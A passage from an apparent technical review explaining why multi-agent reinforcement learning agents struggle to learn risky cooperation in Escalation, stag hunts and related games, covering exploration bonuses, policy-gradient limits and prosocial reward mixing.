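Agents can learn a long streak gradually, though, instead of finding it by luck. If the first joint steps teach each agent to follow the light 80% of the time, the chance of a run of ten rises from one in a trillion to about 1.2%. Reinforcement learning usually makes progress on sparse rewards because each small success makes the next more likely, but in Escalation the second joint step hinders this process.

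### What a random partner teaches

If k = 0.9 and the partner is next to the light and moves at random, the expected next reward after L joint steps is 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.9L for following the light and 0 for stepping away.

Following is worth +0.25 at L = 0, 0.25 − 0.675 = −0.425 at L = 1, and −1.10 at L = 2. An agent therefore learns from early experience to take one joint step and then avoid the next.

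A smaller multiplier would prevent this only if k were below 1/3, where the second step breaks even. Even Nesterov-Rappoport's default of 0.5 is too large.

These figures are for agents on interior squares, where all four moves are open. On an edge square, the partner's chance of following is still 1/4 if it can waste its turn on a blocked move. If only legal moves were available, the chance would be 1/3 on an edge and 1/2 in a corner, and the second step would be worth −0.27 and +0.05 respectively.

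The figures also exclude later rewards. Including them wouldn't change the choice against a partner that stays random, because the later steps are worth even less. If the agent also acts randomly afterwards, and any break or joint exit ends the game, following is worth about +0.22 at L = 0 and −0.50 at L = 1.

At L = 1 and k = 0.9, the critical belief p* is 0.47, so a partner would have to follow the light almost twice as often as a random one does for following to be worthwhile. But the partner is learning from the same kind of losses, and as both agents become less likely to follow at L = 1, following becomes worth even less.

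What the agents learn at L = 0 might still help them at L = 1. A neural network that has learned to chase the light at L = 0 may do the same at L = 1 before it has learned to treat the two differently. If that takes both agents above 0.47, the second step becomes worthwhile. Whether this happens can't be determined from the payoffs alone, because it also depends on the network and the order of the agents' experiences.

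### Relative overgeneralisation

Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation, because an action that is good only with a skilled partner looks bad when averaged over unskilled ones. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) defines it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium because the actions in that equilibrium do better when partners act arbitrarily. The term comes from work on evolutionary algorithms in which separate populations evolve to cooperate.

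Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example. Two agents share every reward and choose among actions A, B and C. They get 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Against a partner that chooses at random, A earns −3 on average and B or C earns −2, so both agents drift away from the best action. A becomes the better choice only when the partner picks it more than 2/5 of the time, and random play gives 1/3. (If the agent that avoided A paid nothing, as in Escalation, the threshold would be 2/3.)

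A penalty isn't even necessary. In an example from Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, two agents share a reward of 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. If they choose a with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is

1 − p − q + 3pq

When the agents' probabilities of choosing a, p and q, are both 0.1, lone attempts reduce the expected reward by 0.2 and joint successes add only 0.03. Policy gradient pushes both agents towards b whenever each chooses a less than a third of the time. A single controller choosing both actions wouldn't have this problem, because it could make joint success more likely without making lone attempts more likely.

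An untrained pair in that game starts at one half, safely above the threshold. In Escalation it starts at one quarter, below the threshold of 0.47 at L = 1.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues prove that with a strong enough bonus for random behaviour, called entropy regularisation, their algorithm converges to the best policy for the combined objective of reward plus bonus, up to estimation and approximation errors. But that objective rewards agents for staying random, which makes them unreliable partners in Escalation.

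The same averaging distorts methods that learn one value for the whole team. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested QMIX, a widely used method that combines separate values for each agent into a value for the team. In their game, the agents share a reward of 8 if both choose the best action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX valued the best pair of actions at −7.76, partly because it can't represent how the value of one agent's action depends on the other's. The training data also contained far more mismatches than joint successes, and each outcome counted in proportion to its frequency.

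One remedy gives each agent a second network that is used only to choose exploratory moves and learns mainly from results better than its current estimate. With this addition, QMIX estimated the value of the best pair of moves at 7.8. The method is related to risk-seeking exploration, in which agents give extra weight to good outcomes.

When the penalty for attempting a task alone is small, increasing ordinary exploration can be enough for agents to learn to cooperate. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a hunting game in which a joint capture earns a reward of 10 and a lone attempt brings the team a penalty of 2. Never attempting a capture is a stable outcome only when agents explore rarely. With adjusted settings, agents learned to capture the prey when the penalty was 2 but still failed when it was 5.

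The payoffs may explain this. Each agent has six actions, so a partner acting at random attempts a capture with probability 1/6. That is enough to make joining in worthwhile at a penalty of 2, where the probability must be above 1/7, but not at a penalty of 5, where it must be above 1/4. This calculation treats the hunt as a single decision and ignores the movement needed to reach the prey.

### What exploration bonuses reward

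An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching something new, which gives an agent a reason to keep trying when the game gives no reward. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest kind, the count-based bonus. The program counts the visits n to each state and adds a bonus that shrinks as n grows, such as 1/n or 1/√n. With 1/√n, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

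Suppose an agent in Escalation gets this bonus for reaching a streak of two. The bonus would have to be at least 1.7 to offset the expected loss from following with a random partner, since 0.25 × (1 + 1.7) = 0.675. A bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, is never that large. A bonus of 5/√n is large enough for the first eight visits, after which following loses reward on average unless the partner has become more reliable.

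A longer streak earns no extra bonus if the program counts only positions, which are all that Tang and colleagues' agents observe.

Counting doesn't work when almost every observation is unique, as with video images. Burda and colleagues therefore use two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other trains on the agent's observations to predict the first one's output. The prediction error is large on unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar, so it can serve as the bonus. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same input. This avoids a problem with predicting the game's next image, which would give a lasting bonus for anything inherently random, such as television static.

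This method, random network distillation, worked well in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Burda and colleagues also noticed that a bonus can make agents too cautious if dying cuts off all future novelty, so they let the bonus carry over from one game to the next. In Escalation, this would keep a broken streak from cutting off future bonuses, but the penalty for breaking it would remain.

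A long streak is reachable only while the partner cooperates, whereas in the single-player game Montezuma's Revenge, a room stays reachable once the player has learned to reach it. A bonus can reward an agent for reaching L = 10, but at k = 0.9 the agent still needs 90% confidence in its partner to take the next step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism that curiosity bonuses explore states effectively but can't redirect agents that have already settled on a poor solution.

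*MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) has agents commit to one joint plan per episode by giving them all the same random signal at the start and making their behaviour depend on it throughout. A separate policy learns which signals lead to high rewards. Training also adds a reward when another network can work out the signal from what the agents did, so that different signals produce different behaviour. In a ten-step game that required a fixed sequence of joint actions, MAVEN reached the highest possible total reward, 13, while QMIX stayed at 10.

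Shared commitment avoids the (1/16)ⁿ problem. If one signal in eight came to mean "chase the light", a pair would attempt a long streak in about an eighth of its early episodes. Each agent would also have some reason to trust the other, since both had received the same signal.

However, the extra reward is for distinctive behaviour, useful or not, so the agents could also earn it by walking to opposite corners. Attempts to chase the light would also bring penalties until both agents could do it reliably, and those penalties could teach the separate policy to avoid that signal. In Tang and colleagues' Monster-Hunt experiments, agents trained with MAVEN or count-based bonuses earned clearly less than agents trained on randomised rewards.

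### Exploring jointly

Recent work tries to reward novelty in agents' joint behavior. An agent that has visited every square alone has no new squares to find, even if it has never stood on most of them with its partner. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) bases each agent's reward on how much its observation changes the likelihood of the combined observation. Adding an ordinary bonus for individual novelty improved the results further. In Escalation, a reward like this would at least distinguish joint visits to the light from lone ones.

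Bonuses can also draw agents away from the task. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) maximises exploration on the condition that agents keep the task performance they have already reached. Its method beat strong alternatives on three sets of benchmark tasks. In Escalation, this condition could hinder learning if applied strictly, because a pair that reliably earns one point and leaves would have to risk that point to learn the second step.

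*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) trains agents to reach a specified goal, with a reward of 1 when they are there and 0 otherwise. The agents explored effectively without a bonus. In Escalation, a designer could set a streak of 20 as the goal. But this reward leaves out the penalty for being left alone, so success would show that agents can find a long streak without showing that they would risk one in the original game.

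The right amount of exploration is hard to choose. *ARMS* (2026), which learns a denser reward signal from a sparse one, reports that agents that explored too little fell into repetitive movements that earned a small reward half the time, and couldn't recover. But Mahajan and colleagues show that, for a fixed amount of training, more random exploration can lower QMIX's chance of learning the best action.

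Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect among 900 agents that shared one network and played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Cooperation collapsed as exploration increased. Dividing the agents among ten separate networks reduced the damage, which suggests that sharing a network was part of the cause. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In a prisoner's dilemma where defection damages the environment, moderate exploration can lead agents to cooperate from any starting point if they care enough about the future. Agents in both games had a greedy reason to defect and got frequent rewards, so neither result transfers directly to Escalation.

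### The hidden-gifts study

Agents can also fail to learn cooperation when helping does not reduce their own reward. Malenfant and Richards (2025) show this in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* with their Manitokan task, named after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains of leaving goods at effigies for others to use.

Two agents move on a four-by-four grid, and each sees only the nine squares around it. Each has its own locked door, but they share one key. An agent that opens its door gets a reward of 0.5 immediately. If both doors are open within 150 steps, each agent gets another 1 and the episode ends. To earn this second reward, the agent that opens its door first has to drop the key for its partner.

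An agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner has already used it and left it there, which is why Malenfant and Richards call dropping the key a hidden gift. The agent that drops the key is rewarded only later, and only if its partner has learned how to use a key.

The experiments covered nine algorithms, including QMIX and MAVEN, with ten runs each. Each run had 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the game, partly to make rewards less sparse. With all nine algorithms, trained agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Those trained with QMIX, MAVEN and two related methods stopped dropping the key altogether. Some of the others learned to open their own doors and then kept the key. Random play sometimes reached the collective reward and training made it rarer, so the failure wasn't simply that agents couldn't find it.

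Malenfant and Richards then gave the agents more information:

| Added to what each agent observes | Plain policy gradient | Other algorithms tested |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Below random play | Below random play |
| Whether its door is open and whether it holds the key | Below random play | Below random play |
| The above, plus its own last action | Far above random play, but very variable | Still failed |

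The last action helped because the networks had a memory, so an agent could connect the collective reward with having dropped the key earlier. One past action worked about as well as eight or sixteen, but shuffling the order of eight past actions reduced success almost to zero. It isn't clear why the other algorithms didn't benefit. One of them was a version of PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Malenfant and Richards suggest this limit may cause trouble when the partner keeps changing.

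To make the successful agents more consistent, they added a correction to the policy gradient that estimates how changes in the partner's policy during training affect the collective reward. A version that used only the agent's own policy, because both agents should end up behaving alike, gave the steadiest results. The method requires the designer to separate the individual reward from the collective one. Its derivation also assumes an episode in which both doors opened, and the correction is zero when there is no collective reward. It can therefore stabilise cooperation that agents have already found, but it can't produce the first success.

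Giving agents an extra point for dropping the key after opening the door sped up learning. But training them on the collective reward alone greatly reduced success, apparently because the small reward for opening a door had helped them learn to use the key at all. Escalation's risk-free first joint step has a similar role.

The standard task doesn't penalise an agent for giving up the key, so learned avoidance of a penalty can't explain the failures. In one variation, though, agents lost points for every step they held the key after opening their door. Malenfant and Richards intended this penalty to encourage agents to drop the key, but the agents seemed to avoid the key altogether, much as an agent in Escalation can learn to avoid the light after one joint step.

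## What standard learning algorithms settle on

When the penalty for cooperating alone is large enough, agents trained with most standard learning algorithms end up not cooperating. Tang and colleagues proved a version of this for the simplest case, a stag hunt with two agents and two actions. They and other groups then trained standard algorithms on Escalation and similar games, and usually got the same result.

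### A limit on policy gradient

The theorem covers a single round of the stag hunt. Each agent has one number to learn, its probability of hunting the stag, and that number starts anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. Let ε be what an agent gains by hunting with a willing partner instead of playing safe, divided by what it loses by hunting alone. If ε is below 1, policy gradient reaches the hunting equilibrium with a probability of at most

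1 − (1/(1 + ε))²

The proof depends on the direction of the first update. The value 1/(1 + ε) is the critical belief p* in different notation. If both agents start below it, which happens with probability (1/(1 + ε))², they end up choosing the hare, so policy gradient can succeed only in the remaining cases.

With a payoff of −10 for hunting alone, ε is 1/11 and the bound is 16%. With a payoff of −100, the bound is 2%.

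Even these figures overstate the success rate, because they count every pair in which at least one agent starts above p*, and most such pairs still fail. For example, if one agent starts at 0.95 and the other at 0.5 with the −10 payoff, the first agent's probability falls about 12 times as fast as the second's rises, so both are soon below p*. When both agents make small, exact updates with the same learning rate, a pair succeeds only if the average of its two starting probabilities is above p*. The chance of starting with such an average is 2(1 − p*)² when p* is at least one half.

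| Payoff for hunting alone | p* | Upper bound from the theorem | Chance with small, exact updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.86 | 27% | 4.1% |
| −10 | 0.92 | 16% | 1.4% |
| −20 | 0.95 | 9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 0.98 | 4% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.99 | 2% | 0.02% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the number of random restarts needed to find the hunting equilibrium grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. With exact updates it grows roughly with the square of 1/ε, from an average of 72 restarts at −10 to about 5,200 at −100.

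### One step of Escalation

For a single decision in Escalation after ten joint steps at k = 0.9, ε is 1/9, which gives the 19% bound mentioned earlier. With small, exact updates, the chance would be 2%.

This bound accounts for neither what agents learn at shorter lengths nor later rewards. If a partner that continues now will stay until step 50, continuing gains 40 points instead of 1. ε is then above 1, outside the theorem's range, but the same reasoning would raise the bound to 97%.

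The assumption about starting policies is wrong in the other direction. An untrained agent choosing among four moves follows the light about a quarter of the time, whereas the theorem assumes a probability drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. At L = 2, where p* is 0.64, the theorem allows a success rate of up to 59%, but two agents that both start at one quarter would fail every time unless chance or earlier learning changed their policies.

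### Results in the stag hunt

Tang and colleagues tested the policy gradient method PPO on the one-round game with ten random seeds, using payoffs of −5, −20, −50 and −100 for hunting alone. PPO rarely reached the hunting equilibrium, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

Repeating the game didn't lead the agents to cooperate. In a ten-round version with the −50 payoff, each agent could see what both had done in the previous round, so it could have learned to hunt only with a partner that hunted. In all three runs, the pairs earned exactly 20 points in total, which is what two agents get by both taking the hare in every round. They would have earned 80 if both had hunted every time.

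Liu and colleagues trained five standard methods on their own ten-round stag hunt, with five seeds each:

- IAC, in which each agent learns independently
- MADDPG and MAPPO, which use information about all the agents during training
- LIAM, which learns to model the other agents
- LOLA, which takes account of how its own updates will change what its partner learns

All five algorithms settled on the safe choice. They also failed to cooperate in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, although LOLA, unlike ordinary independent learners, has access to its partner's policy.

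A comparison in Nesterov-Rappoport's thesis suggests that the size of the payoff differences matters as well as the threshold p*. Simple Q-learners, which keep a table of estimated values, learned to cooperate about 15% of the time in a "low risk" stag hunt and never in a "high risk" one. If a lone cooperator gets 0, p* is 0.8 in both games, but the difference in payoff between the right and wrong choice is 2.5 times as large in the high-risk game, whatever the partner does. Larger differences probably let the agents settle on defection sooner, before chance could raise their rate of cooperation above p*.

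### Results in Monster-Hunt

In Monster-Hunt, two agents share a five-by-five grid with two apples and a monster that moves towards the nearer agent. An agent earns 5 points for catching the monster with the other agent, earns 2 for an apple, and loses 2 for meeting the monster alone. The penalty doesn't grow, so the game tests whether agents find risky cooperation at all.

Tang and colleagues compared six baselines over three seeds:

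- plain policy gradient
- policy gradient with shared rewards
- the best of many separate policy gradient runs
- policy gradient with a count-based exploration bonus
- MAVEN, the joint-plan method described earlier
- DIAYN, which first trains a set of distinguishable policies without using the game's rewards

All six ended with clearly lower rewards than agents whose training used randomised rewards.

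Zhou and colleagues trained such agents 20 times in succession with each method and sorted the resulting policies by type. Plain policy gradient and random network distillation learned only to eat apples, as did DIPG, which rewards a policy for visiting different states from earlier policies. MAVEN also found a cooperative policy, in which both agents go to a corner and wait for the monster to come to them. None of these methods learned the best policy, which is to stay together and chase the monster.

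In Liu and colleagues' higher-penalty version, all five of their baselines settled on safe, non-cooperative play.

In a similar game, by contrast, Nesterov-Rappoport saw more cooperation when the penalty for meeting the stag alone was higher. He trained deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action, with penalties of 0.5 and 1. At the lower penalty, the agents mostly gathered plants and hunted the stag only occasionally. At the higher penalty, they did the same for the first half of the run and then began to seek out the stag together.

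The stag in this game chases the agents, so gathering plants isn't entirely safe. A higher penalty makes being caught away from the partner worse, which could encourage agents to stay together. But the thesis describes only one run at each penalty, so chance could also explain the difference. In Escalation, by contrast, an agent can always avoid the penalty by staying off the light.

### Results in Escalation

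The clearest negative result comes from Zhou and colleagues, who used k = 0.9 and ended the game when a streak broke. Plain policy gradient, DIPG and random network distillation found no cooperative equilibrium in ten rounds of training with each of three seeds. Plain policy gradient started each round from a new random network, so it failed in all 30 of its attempts. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 10% would be unlikely to produce that result.

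The agents fail more completely than the payoffs alone would predict. Zhou and colleagues count an equilibrium for every streak length, so taking one joint step and then leaving together should be an equilibrium too. That first step carries no penalty, and following the light is worth slightly more than avoiding it, even with a random partner. The agents may not have met on the light often enough to learn this. At the rate estimated earlier for random play, each batch of 6,400 training steps would contain only about ten first meetings.

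Liu and colleagues' five baselines also did much worse than their own method in Escalation, this time with k = 1.5 and a game that continued after a break. A stripped-down version of their method, with ordinary random exploration, did badly too. These results are harder to interpret because they are reported as rewards, not streak lengths. Agents could earn a low reward by avoiding the light, or by making several short streaks and losing most of their points to penalties.

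Training paused every 50 episodes for a test in which each agent took the action it rated highest, with no random exploration. The baselines' poor results therefore reflect the policies they had learned, not random moves during the test.

In Nesterov-Rappoport's low-risk version, two standard deep Q-networks did learn to cooperate. They made almost no progress for about the first 15,000 of 20,000 episodes. Over the last 5,000, their average reward rose to 50, with a maximum of about 90 in episodes of 100 steps.

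| Study | Standard methods | k | After a break | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Policy gradient, DIPG, random network distillation | 0.9 | Game ends | No cooperative equilibrium |
| Liu and colleagues | IAC, MADDPG, MAPPO, LIAM, LOLA | 1.5 | Play continues | Low rewards |
| Nesterov-Rappoport | Deep Q-network | "Low risk" | Play continues | Average reward of 50 after a long delay |

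Several differences could explain why his agents succeeded. The penalty multiplier may have been lower, a broken streak didn't end the game, and the light stayed where it was after a break, so a pair could quickly try again. The learning algorithm was also different.

The long delay shows why failures need careful interpretation, since anyone who had stopped that run at 15,000 episodes would have concluded that the agents couldn't learn the game. However, Nesterov-Rappoport cautions that chance strongly affects his results and that another run might turn out differently.

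### Cooperation learned and lost in Agar.io

Agents in these grid games mostly failed to start cooperating. In Tang and colleagues' version of Agar.io, they started and then stopped.

Two learning agents and five scripted ones control round cells that grow by eating smaller cells. The scripted cells run away and move faster than the learning agents, so hunting alone is difficult. Two agents can catch a cell more easily by surrounding it, but they have to stay close together. If one agent is at least 1.2 times as large as the other, it can eat its partner and gain all of its partner's mass.

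Tang and colleagues describe the same sequence in training with plain policy gradient. The agents first learned to hunt and sometimes did so together. Then one ate the other by accident and received a large immediate reward, which made attacks more likely. In the end, the agents kept apart and hunted alone.

One network controlled both agents, which probably made them become aggressive faster. When an attack earned a reward, the update made both agents more aggressive, including the one that had just lost its mass.

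The table shows end-of-training results, averaged over three seeds. An agent loses points for losing mass in the standard setting but not in the aggressive one, so rewards aren't comparable between the two. A joint hunt means catching a scripted cell while the partner is nearby.

| Setting and method | Reward | Joint hunts | Attacks on partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: plain policy gradient | 1.08 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
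| Standard: with random network distillation | 2.79 | 1.35 | 0.24 |
| Standard: best of several policy gradient runs | 3.82 | 1.94 | 0.30 |
| Aggressive: plain policy gradient | 3.55 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Aggressive: with random network distillation | 3.19 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Aggressive: best of several policy gradient runs | 3.35 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

In the standard setting, the outcome depended heavily on luck. Under plain policy gradient, the frequency of joint hunts had a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The "best of several" row, which keeps only the most successful run of the same algorithm, has four times as many joint hunts, so cooperation survived in some runs.

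In the aggressive setting, even the best runs had almost no joint hunts. The smaller agent had less to fear because losing mass no longer lowered its score, but the larger agent could still gain by attacking.

That limits what we can learn from Agar.io about Escalation, where leaving earns no reward. If one agent's accidental departure led to a loss of cooperation in Escalation, it would have to do so through its effect on the agent left behind.

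### Exploration and shared networks

More random action during training can also leave agents less cooperative at the end, as in Weng and Lee's study of 900 agents sharing one network. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each agent 1 and mutual defection earned 0, while defecting on a cooperator earned the defector 1 + D and the cooperator −D. Fear and greed therefore both equaled D, which the researchers varied from 0.10 to 0.40.

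The network trained for 95,000 steps while the randomness of its choices was gradually reduced. Learning was then turned off, and cooperation was measured for 5,000 more steps. All the test periods used the same low level of randomness, so differences between them reflect what the agents had learned. Across 30 seeds, final cooperation fell steadily as D or the amount of exploration in training increased. At D = 0.25, more exploration also shrank the difference between the network's estimated values for cooperating and defecting almost to zero.

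Part of the problem was that the network's input included only what an agent and its neighbours had done in the previous round. From that, the network couldn't distinguish a neighbour that defected while exploring from one that had settled on defection. When Weng and Lee added two inputs, how random the agents' choices currently were and how far training had progressed, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. Adding only one helped much less.

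Splitting the agents among ten networks reduced this damage but lowered cooperation overall. Weng and Lee had to use different cutoffs to compare where cooperation collapsed in the two designs, 55% cooperation for the single network and 15% for the ten networks.

The study is good evidence that exploration can keep a shared network from learning to cooperate. Because it compares the end points of separate training runs, it doesn't show whether cooperation rises and then falls within one run. The problem of interpreting a neighbour's defection could still arise in Escalation, where an agent left alone early in training can't tell whether its partner left on purpose or was exploring.

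### Cycles of cooperation and collapse

In *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, Compte (2023) tracked cooperation over time between two Q-learners that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no memory of past moves. Each agent received 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2.5 for defecting against a cooperator and −0.5 for cooperating with a defector. Each agent estimated one value for cooperating and one for defecting, and updated an estimate only after taking that action.

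Their play went through a cycle:

1. Both agents mostly defect. An agent that tries cooperating alone gets −0.5, which confirms that defection is better.
2. By chance, both try cooperating at the same time. If this happens often enough in a short period, both estimates for cooperation rise above those for defection, and the agents cooperate.
3. The two agents' estimates drift apart, and one begins to defect while the other still cooperates. A disorganised phase follows, with a mixture of one-sided and mutual defection.
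4. Mutual defection pays less than the agents have come to expect, so their estimates for defection fall. If both agents return to cooperation together, step 2 resumes. If the disorder lasts too long, all the estimates fall and the agents are back at step 1.

Compte simulated 90 runs of 10,000 rounds each, all beginning in mutual defection. The agents explored 10% of the time, and each new result counted for half of the updated estimate. They left mutual defection at some point in 92% of runs but cooperated jointly in only 16% of rounds.

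Exploring 20% of the time raised the escape rate to 100%, but joint cooperation fell to about 7% of rounds. When agents learned more slowly, with each new result counting for only a tenth of the estimate, no pair escaped at any exploration rate Compte tested. Exploration and fast learning helped agents discover cooperation but also made it harder to keep.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes similar cycles and finds that Q-learners can sustain cooperation only if they explore less than a certain amount. It explains that a defecting agent rarely tries cooperating, so its high estimate of cooperation's value falls slowly. When defection stops being rewarding, both agents return to cooperation at about the same time, and neither learns how little reward it would get by cooperating alone.

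A growing penalty would make that lesson harder to miss. Suppose an Escalation agent counts only the next reward and has learned that following the light is worth 1. If its partner leaves after L joint steps, a Q-learner with learning rate η (the weight on each new result) lowers its estimate to (1 − η) − ηkL. The estimate falls below 0, the value of stopping, when

L > (1 − η) / (ηk)

This limit is the same as the one for a partner that fails at a steady rate, with the learning rate η replacing the failure rate. At k = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the limit is 10, so one bad experience after 11 joint steps is enough to make the agent stop at that length. At η = 0.5, one bad experience after two joint steps is enough. The agent would then leave its partner to continue alone at that length, and the partner would learn to stop too. To restore cooperation there, both would have to try the step again at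 about the same time.

Cooperation lost in this way would disappear from the longest streaks first. Agents that count later rewards would keep cooperating through many more abandonments. If continuing from step ten to step 50 is worth 40 points and η is 0.1, the estimate falls below zero only after 17 abandonments in a row. This prediction follows from the learning rule, and none of the Escalation studies above reports the streak lengths over training needed to test it.

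### Stopping after L steps or never starting

There is much more direct evidence that standard learners never start cooperating in Escalation than that they cooperate for L steps and then stop. Zhou and colleagues' baselines found no cooperative equilibrium. Their own method found various stopping points by deliberately searching for variety, not through ordinary training.

Peysakhovich and Lerer found that average payoffs fell smoothly as risk increased, which is consistent with agents stopping earlier when the penalty is higher. But very different behaviour can produce the same average. If breaks and joint exits both end the game, pairs could average ten joint steps because every pair stops at ten, or because one pair in five reaches 50 and the others never start.

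Nesterov-Rappoport's thesis comes closest to reporting an observed stop. He infers that his agents usually kept a streak going for almost the whole episode, then played a game of chicken at the end to see which would take the penalty. His figures don't establish this. The average reward of 50 is well below the maximum of about 90, and it could have come from many short streaks because play continued after each break. The payoffs don't support a final game of chicken either, since an agent that leaves a willing partner loses a point even on the last step.

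None of these studies documents a pair that learned long streaks in Escalation and then lost them with further training. The best examples of agents learning to cooperate and later ceasing to do so come from Agar.io, Compte's Q-learners and the language models that Piche and colleagues trained. In all of them, an agent could gain by exploiting a partner that was still cooperating.

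## Changing the rewards that agents train on

A designer who can't change the rules of a game may still be able to have agents play the original game but train on different rewards. In Escalation, this change can lower an agent's reward for leaving its partner or reduce the partner's penalty for being left.

### Counting the partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer call an agent prosocial if it trains on a mixture of its own reward and its partner's:

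U = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

The prosociality weight α is 0 for a selfish agent, 0.5 for one that counts its own and its partner's rewards equally, and 1 for a selfless one. Suppose an agent leaves a willing partner after ten joint steps at k = 0.9. Its own reward is 0 and its partner's is −9, so with α = 0.5 it trains on a reward of −4.5.

Their main theorem covers all generalised stag hunts. Raising either agent's α enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting. With the payoffs h, c, m and g defined earlier, the critical belief is

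p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

In the stag hunt where a lone hunter gets −10, raising α from 0 to 0.5 lowers p* from 0.92 to 0.38. The theorem also guarantees a value of α, no higher than 1, at which hunting is at least as good as playing safe whatever the partner does. In this game, that value is 11/13, or about 0.85.

For the next step in Escalation, h is 1, c and m are both 0, and g is −kL. Substituting these gives

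p*(L) = (1 − α)kL / (1 + kL)

This is the selfish agent's threshold multiplied by 1 − α, the same reduction as when the agent that leaves bears a share α of the penalty.

| Joint steps so far (L) | α = 0, k = 0.9 | α = 0.25, k = 0.9 | α = 0.5, k = 0.9 | α = 0.5, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
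| 20 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

At α = 0.5, the threshold stays below one half at every length, as it does when the penalty is split equally, while a selfish agent's threshold approaches 1.

The guarantee in the second half of the theorem doesn't help in Escalation, though, because it requires an α of 1. With any lower α, an agent that is certain its partner will leave should leave too, since continuing alone brings a penalty of (1 − α)kL. Every stopping point therefore remains an equilibrium. Prosociality lets a pair go further with less confidence in each other, but a pair that has settled on stopping at eight can keep doing so.

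### How much prosociality Escalation needs

If the partner fails with probability e at each step, the formula implies that an agent with α of at least e should continue at every length. With a smaller α, it should continue while

L ≤ (1 − e) / (k(e − α))

If a partner fails 10% of the time and k = 0.9, a selfish agent's limit is 10, an agent with α = 0.05 has a limit of 20, and one with α = 0.1 has no limit. A little prosociality is therefore enough to sustain long streaks between agents that are already fairly reliable.

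Untrained agents need a much higher α. A partner choosing at random among four moves follows the light a quarter of the time, so at L = 1 and k = 0.9 the second joint step is worth taking only if α is at least 0.47. Equal weighting barely meets this threshold. It falls short if the game has a fifth action, staying put, because a random partner then follows the light only 20% of the time. At L = 2 it falls short even with four moves, and the pair has to rely on what it learned at shorter lengths.

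Making only one agent prosocial doesn't solve the problem at L = 1. If both agents start with a one-quarter probability of following, exact policy gradient updates raise the prosocial agent's probability at a rate of 0.025 and lower the selfish agent's at a rate of 0.425. The selfish agent soon becomes too unreliable for the prosocial one to follow. This calculation treats L = 1 as a separate game, so learning at L = 0 could still prevent this outcome.

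Prosocial agents can also stay together too long. Suppose one agent fails 10% of the time, the other never fails, and k is 0.9. Their combined reward is highest if they leave together after about 20 joint steps. But with α = 0.5, neither does better by leaving alone, because the partner would probably take a penalty of 18. Continuing until a mistake or the end of the episode earns each agent an average of 5.0 points, slightly less than the 5.4 from leaving together.

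### The two-player experiments

Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested policy gradient on a one-round stag hunt in which agents get 2 each for hunting together and 1 for playing safe. They varied the payoff for hunting alone. The game poses the same decision as one step of Escalation with one point added to every payoff, and a payoff of −8 for hunting alone corresponds to ten joint steps at k = 0.9. Selfish pairs did badly when the payoff for hunting alone was low. Setting α to 0.5 for one agent helped almost as much as setting it for both, though neither change guaranteed success.

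They then compared three conditions in each of their grid games and in Escalation Pong: both agents selfish, one prosocial, and both prosocial. Prosocial agents again had α = 0.5. In every condition, both agents started with random policies and learned by playing each other. Training lasted 500,000 episodes in Escalation, 200,000 in Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest, and 380,000 games in Pong. They measured the average payoff of the agent whose prosociality the designer controlled in the mixed condition.

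They repeated the comparison at several levels of risk. In Escalation and Pong, more risk meant a higher penalty multiplier, and in Markov Stag Hunt it meant a larger loss for meeting the stag alone. In general, agents coordinated less when the risk was greater and more when they were prosocial. The effect of prosociality was weakest in Markov Stag Hunt and in Harvest at extremely high risk.

In both Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with prosociality as well as with risk, because a pair can respond to a slightly higher α by cooperating for slightly longer. Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest lack such intermediate policies.

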